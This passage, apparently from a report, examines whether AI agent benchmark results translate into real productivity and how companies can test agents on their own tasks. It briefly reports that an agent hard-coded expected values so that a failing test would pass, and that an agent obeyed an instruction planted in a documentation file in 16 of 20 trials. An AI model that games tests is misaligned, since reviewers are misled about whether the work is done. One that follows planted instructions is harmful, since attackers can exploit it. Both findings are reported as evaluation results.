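Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers. A research manager who planned around the 46% figure would greatly underestimate agents on the monitoring tasks and overestimate them on the coding tasks.

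OpenAI explained its approach in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the details may differ.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier can't classify 20 of 100 tasks and finds that 37 of the other 80 succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how many of the 20 succeeded.

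The average success rate could also rise without better agents if researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose the tasks are all either monitoring or serving code, and agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better models.

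In another respect, the figures understate how useful the agents are, because they count only tasks the agents complete without help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A person who corrects an agent twice in an afternoon may still save several hours, but ordinary benchmarks don't include such corrections.

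OpenAI built the agents, employed the people who used them and designed the measurement. Its researchers know the tools unusually well, so another company's staff might get worse results from the same models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

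### Whether people save time

Using an agent can take more time than it saves, even when someone accepts its work, because people have to write instructions, wait, check the result and ask for corrections. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

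METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 to measure the net effect. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. The developers thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

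That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR started a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results from METR (2026). A negative number means that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
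| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than estimated. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR they had held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

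Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, which saves 4.5 of the 20 hours, or 22.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

Several developers had also started running agents in the background while they worked on something else, which made it unclear how many hours to count for each task. Some did not finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others' work differed in quality depending on whether they had AI, for example in how many tests it included.

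A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer. Its overall figure of 20% deliberately uses assumptions that favor high speedups, to explore how much selection might matter. That figure is a plausible upper scenario for the trial's participants, but no reanalysis can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

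METR has since tried a design that avoids part of the problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

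This comes closer than the earlier trials to measuring what a better model is worth, because both groups had AI. But it was a pilot with one task, and a computer can measure the result by timing the script, so the job resembles a benchmark more than most office work does. The 1.8 figure also applies only to the hours spent on this job. If similar jobs take up a tenth of someone's week, the better model would free about 4% of the week.

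### Whether the organization produces more

AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the value they produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

METR suggests that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. Counting the whole week as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

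Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

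The other limit on output is that most work has several stages, and AI speeds up only some of them. If a stage takes up a share f of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the speedup for the whole project is:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes 30 days of a 100-day software project and AI doubles its speed. The project then takes 85 days, a speedup of about 1.18 times. Even instant coding would cut it only to 70 days. If faster coding also produces more bugs, and review grows from 20 days to 30, the project takes 95 days, saving 5 days instead of 15.

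Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this pattern across 718 firms. Their data cover 300 million work events, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at those that had not. This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

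Both simple coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, code review was the obstacle. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that much code that passes tests is not ready to merge, although the two studies measured different models and kinds of project.

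Scientists report a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

Scientists can produce more even as their backlog of untested ideas grows. For example, a laboratory might come up with ten hypotheses a month and test eight without AI, then come up with 20 and test ten with it. Its output would rise by 25%, while its backlog would grow by ten a month instead of two. The scientists' answers show that ideas have outpaced testing in many laboratories, but not how much more those laboratories have discovered.

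Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. The scientists also said they spent substantial time verifying AI output, and they described a drift toward safer research questions. If the questions become less ambitious, a count of finished studies would overstate the gain. The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and the study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, the first two of which develop AI.

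Activity inside AI companies has increased quickly. OpenAI's September report describes researchers writing more code and running more experiments, but the company's computing power also grew over the period. OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these activities have. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of its Codex tool, and estimated how long they would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the estimate was more than 24 hours. Merging shows that the changes were accepted, but the estimates came from AI models, and hours of effort don't measure value.

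An agent's work can also help people who never use its output directly. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell as agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions to improve other systems instead. A benchmark that scores each repair separately would not measure this benefit.

The strongest evidence of faster output at a whole company comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance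 explains about 80% of the acceleration.

However, METR measured Anthropic's output with benchmarks. If benchmark gains shrink in ordinary work, Anthropic could be raising scores twice as fast without making its models more useful to customers at that pace. METR also had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against, so it had to infer the cause of the speedup from company data and interviews.

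### Whether a lead over another system carries over

A benchmark can rank two systems correctly and still exaggerate the better one's lead. If system A beats system B by 70% to 60% on a benchmark but by 40% to 38% at work, the ranking holds but the lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. The smaller lead would matter to a buyer deciding whether A is worth twice the price of B.

Even a perfect correlation between models' benchmark scores and their success rates at work would not show that a lead stays the same size. If every model's success rate at work were a fifth of its benchmark score, the correlation would be 1, but a ten-point lead on the benchmark would be a two-point lead at work.

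METR's merge study allows a comparison of test scores with maintainers' acceptance, although it covers only five models and the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. The four Claude models ranked in the same order on both measures, but the gains differed in size. Opus 4 had nine more passes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but almost no more acceptances.

GPT-5, the only model from another company, had a much larger gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers than the Claude models did. The adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points across all five models and 20.6 across the four Claude models, which implies about 39 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 passed the tests on 64% of the tasks, second only to Sonnet 4.5, but its adjusted acceptance rate was only about 26%. The Claude models averaged about 33%, even with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet included, so GPT-5 probably ranked lower on acceptance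 than on tests. METR attributes its weakness to code quality.

This suggests that rankings are more likely to hold between successive models from one company than between models that behave differently. A model that reasons better can also lose its advantage when the same obstacle stops both it and a weaker model. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of web agents that get stuck on pop-up windows and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

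Fugu-Ultra leads Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro by 73.7% to 69.2%, but a lead that small could easily change when maintainers decide which passing patches to accept. If they accepted 50% of Fugu-Ultra's, they would need to accept just over 53% of Opus's for the two to tie. Acceptance rates differed much more in METR's study, whose figures imply that maintainers would have merged about 27% of GPT-5's passing patches and about 42% of the Claude models'.

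It is hard to predict whether the acceptance step would improve or worsen the code a combined system produces. A system that chooses among patches by running tests favors patches that pass, whether or not the code is readable. A reviewer model could improve the code if its instructions cover the project's conventions. The quality of Fugu-Ultra's patches may also depend on which worker writes them.

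None of these studies compares a combined system with a single model in real work. The merge study tested individual models, and METR's developer trials compared work with AI and work without it. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, but a success rate for all delegated tasks doesn't show whether the extra agents helped. Fugu's beta users described large savings, but they had no comparison group. METR's fixed-task design would suit this comparison. Some people would be randomly assigned the combined system and others its best worker model, with the same budget for both.

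## How to test a system on one's own workload

A company can learn more from running two systems on its own past work than from published scores, which depend on other people's tasks and standards. Suppose a software company uses a single-model agent to repair bugs and is considering replacing it with a combined system. The company needs to know whether its programmers would accept more of the new system's patches, and whether the improvement is worth the price.

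### Choosing the tasks

The company should draw tasks at random from recent work, for example 300 of the bug reports it closed in the past six months. If staff choose the tasks, they will probably favor clear or memorable ones. A random sample also includes duplicates and reports that nobody could reproduce, which the agent will have to handle in practice. If security faults are rare but important, the company can include extra ones and give each less weight in the average.

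For each task, the agent should have the same information the original programmer had. It gets the code as it was before the fix, without the later project history or any comments that reveal the answer.

The company then sets aside 200 of the tasks for the final test and uses the other 100 for development. Its engineers can use the development tasks to adjust the systems' instructions and settings as often as they like, but they should not look at the final test tasks until both systems are ready.

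Both systems need this preparation, because the old agent's instructions may have been adjusted over months and a new model may do badly with them. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) matches common failures, such as misusing tools or forgetting earlier instructions, with changes to the harness that can compensate for them.

### Deciding what counts as acceptable

The company should write down its standard before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust it to favor a particular system. For a patch, the standard might be that it fixes the reported fault, breaks nothing else and needs no more than five minutes of editing. For a security scan, Arize's *How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing* recommends counting the findings that a person confirms, because a model's "high severity" label doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists.

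Correctness may not be the only requirement. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of building customer service agents, also requires an agent to be cheap to run, quick to answer and built on approved providers' models. A company can avoid an expensive comparison by checking such requirements first. For example, a company that must keep its code away from a certain provider may have to rule out Fugu-Ultra, because users can't exclude models from its pool.

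The tasks should include some that the agent can't honestly complete. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, describes a coding task where the honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from the same family, the agent wrote the expected value directly into the code so the test would pass. A company that counted passing tests would have accepted this work.

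### Running both systems

Both systems should attempt the same tasks with the same tools, time limits and grader. The company can either give them equal budgets or run each at its normal settings and record the cost.

Comparing results before and after switching models gives much weaker evidence, because it doesn't separate the effect of the model from other changes. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarizes a talk about coding agents at the financial company Revolut. When Revolut moved to the open model GLM 5.1, its measure of coding time improved by about 60%, and the time from starting a feature to having it ready to deploy improved by about 70%. But cheaper access also encouraged engineers to use AI for more kinds of work, so the gains may have come from using it more often rather than from a better model.

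Reviewers should not know which system wrote which patch. The company can remove names and standard phrases, then show the two patches for each task in random order, because a reviewer who has just read one patch will understand the second more quickly. A second reviewer should also grade some of the tasks, since METR's merge study showed that even experienced maintainers disagree about what to accept.

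Automatic grading would be cheaper, but companies have become more cautious about relying on it. In VentureBeat surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems on automatic checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

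### Comparing the results task by task

Suppose the final test gives these results:

| | Old system succeeds | Old system fails |
|---|---|---|
| New system succeeds | 120 tasks | 24 tasks |
| New system fails | 12 tasks | 44 tasks |

The new system succeeds on 144 of the 200 tasks (72%) and the old one on 132 (66%). To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the company can use a paired comparison known as McNemar's test:

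z = (24 − 12) / √(24 + 12) = 2

The formula leaves out the 164 tasks on which the systems agree, because each adds the same amount to both totals and so doesn't affect the difference. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 36 tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. In 36 tosses, the average number of heads is 18 and the standard deviation is 3, so 24 heads is two standard deviations above the average.

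Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time by the usual approximation, or 6.5% by an exact calculation. This is fairly good evidence that the new system is better, though a careful buyer might want more.

Pairing the results by task makes the standard error much smaller here. If the company compared only 72% with 66% and ignored which tasks each system solved, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points and z would be 1.3.

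The tasks on which the systems agree still affect the size of the gain, because they count toward the total. Twelve extra successes are a gain of 6 percentage points in 200 tasks but only 0.6 in 2,000. For the 200 tasks in this example, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points.

The company should also base the number of tasks on the likely gain. Suppose that the new system succeeds where the old one fails on 12% of all such tasks, and the old one succeeds where the new one fails on 6%. A test with 200 tasks then has only about an even chance of reaching z = 2, and a test with 400 tasks has about an 80% chance.

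### What an accepted result costs

A better system may still cost too much. Suppose system A costs $2 per run and reviewers accept 70% of its work, while system B costs $8 and reviewers accept 75%. Each review costs $20.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Run and review | $22 | $28 |
| Cost per accepted result | $22 / 0.70 = $31.43 | $28 / 0.75 = $37.33 |
| Expected cost per task if a failure costs $200 | $22 + 0.30 × $200 = $82 | $28 + 0.25 × $200 = $78 |

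A is cheaper per accepted result. That is the right measure if the company can drop a failed task, as it might when looking for optional improvements to its code. But if a programmer has to do each failed task by hand for $200, B is cheaper. B costs $6 more per task and avoids five failures in every 100 tasks, so it pays off when a failure costs more than $6 / 0.05, or $120.

If each failure costs $200, B's acceptance rate has to be at least 3 points higher than A's to cover its extra cost. If the company measured the 5-point lead on 200 tasks, and the systems disagreed about as often as in the earlier example, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The company would need a larger test to be confident that B is worth buying.

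In this example, review costs more than either system. If B's patches were clear enough to review for $14 instead of $20, its price disadvantage would disappear. Mane recommends that reviewers read only the change and its specification, since reading everything the agent read would cancel much of the saving from a cheap model.

The price of a run should include every model call, even those whose results the system threw away. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) compares several ways to combine a cheap model with a strong one on SWE-bench Verified. A cascade called AutoMix cost $59.68 per evaluation, 30% more than using the strong model for everything ($45.90), because it often called both models. Another cascade, FrugalGPT, cost $22.61. A small model can cost more than a large one on the same task if it makes many useless attempts before failing. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*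 (2026) found this with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1.

On customer service tickets, failures can cost far more than the models. Hurley (2026), in *How to test agent cost-efficiency with Braintrust*, compares a system that moves difficult tickets to a stronger model with one that uses the stronger model for every ticket. For 10,000 tickets a month, the first costs about $135 and resolves about 93%, while the second costs $161 and resolves about 85%. If each unresolved ticket costs $5 in staff time, the first system saves about $4,000 a month in staff costs but only $26 in model costs. Braintrust sells tools for testing agents, so it benefits when companies run such comparisons.

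### Replacing a strong model with a cheaper system

Many buyers want the same quality for less money. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. Because the same instructions can lead different models to fail in different ways, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar then measured success on held-out tasks and the full cost of the model calls at three budget settings.

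The 7% in the title excludes the time developers spent on these adjustments. If a frontier model costs 50 cents per conversation, a system that costs 7% as much saves 46.5 cents, so it takes about 32,000 conversations to recover $15,000 of engineering work. A large bank might handle that many quickly, but a small firm might not do so before the next model is released.

Nambiar's method also requires telling successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark's grader already does this, but a company using its own records may need experts to label the runs, which adds another cost.

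Equal scores don't prove that two systems perform equally well. In a 200-task test, if each system solves 18 tasks that the other fails, their scores are equal, but the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points in either direction. A company should decide in advance how much lower a success rate it would accept from a cheaper system, then test on enough tasks to rule out a larger drop.

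Airbnb had enough examples to do this for a narrower job. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha tested a small model that screens content for violations of the company's pricing and payment rules. It had to return a score within 200 milliseconds because the check happens before publication. After Airbnb trained it further on its own data, the model matched frontier quality on 10,000 held-out examples at roughly 1% of the cost. But it makes one judgment per item, so the result is only weak evidence of how well agents work over many steps.

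### When a model or pool changes

Replacing the model in a working product can take a lot of effort. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application.

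| Result of the replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Took almost no extra effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

These percentages are approximate. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 162 enterprises named their main agent platform in VentureBeat's August survey. If the October survey was about that size, roughly 76 respondents had replaced a model, and the 55% would have a standard error of about 6 points. Zapier, which sells tools for switching between AI providers, found a similar pattern in its own survey. There, 58% of those who had tried to move between AI platforms said the move had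 failed or taken much more effort than expected.

Companies build their software around a particular model. PayPal fine-tuned a smaller model for its shopping agent, but has since cut back on fine-tuning because it has to redo the work for every new model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the harness, the software that runs the model, affects results more than the choice among leading models, so Box tests the two together.

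A combined system needs a new test whenever one of its workers changes. The new worker may be better by itself but respond badly to the planner's instructions. DAPLab's *Why your agent needs a model combo optimizer* (2026) recommends testing whole combinations from start to finish, because the output of one step affects the next. The company should draw new tasks for each test and run the current system on them too. If it keeps using the same 200 tasks to choose between versions, those tasks effectively become development tasks.

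### What the test can miss

A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of never appearing in a test of 200. Even if the company sees no dangerous failures in 200 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 15 a week for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week. The company can look for these failures directly by creating situations likely to cause them. Mane tested whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in a project's documentation file, where an attacker could put a harmful one. Mane's instruction was harmless, and the agent obeyed it in 16 of 20 attempts.

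Past tasks also can't show how people will change their work. Staff may hand harder jobs to a better agent, write vaguer requests or check its output less carefully. A trial in daily use can measure these effects, preferably with teams randomly assigned to the new or old system. The company should compare the finished work and the total hours, including time spent on instructions and corrections.

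Quality can also slip after the trial without causing an obvious error, for example when a provider updates a model. Mane recommends tracking the share of work that reviewers accept without changes. If the usual rate is 72% and reviewers check 100 results a week, a 5-point drop in one week could easily be chance, but the same drop over four weeks would be more worrying. The rate could stay high because reviewers have become less careful, so a second person should occasionally check work the first has accepted.
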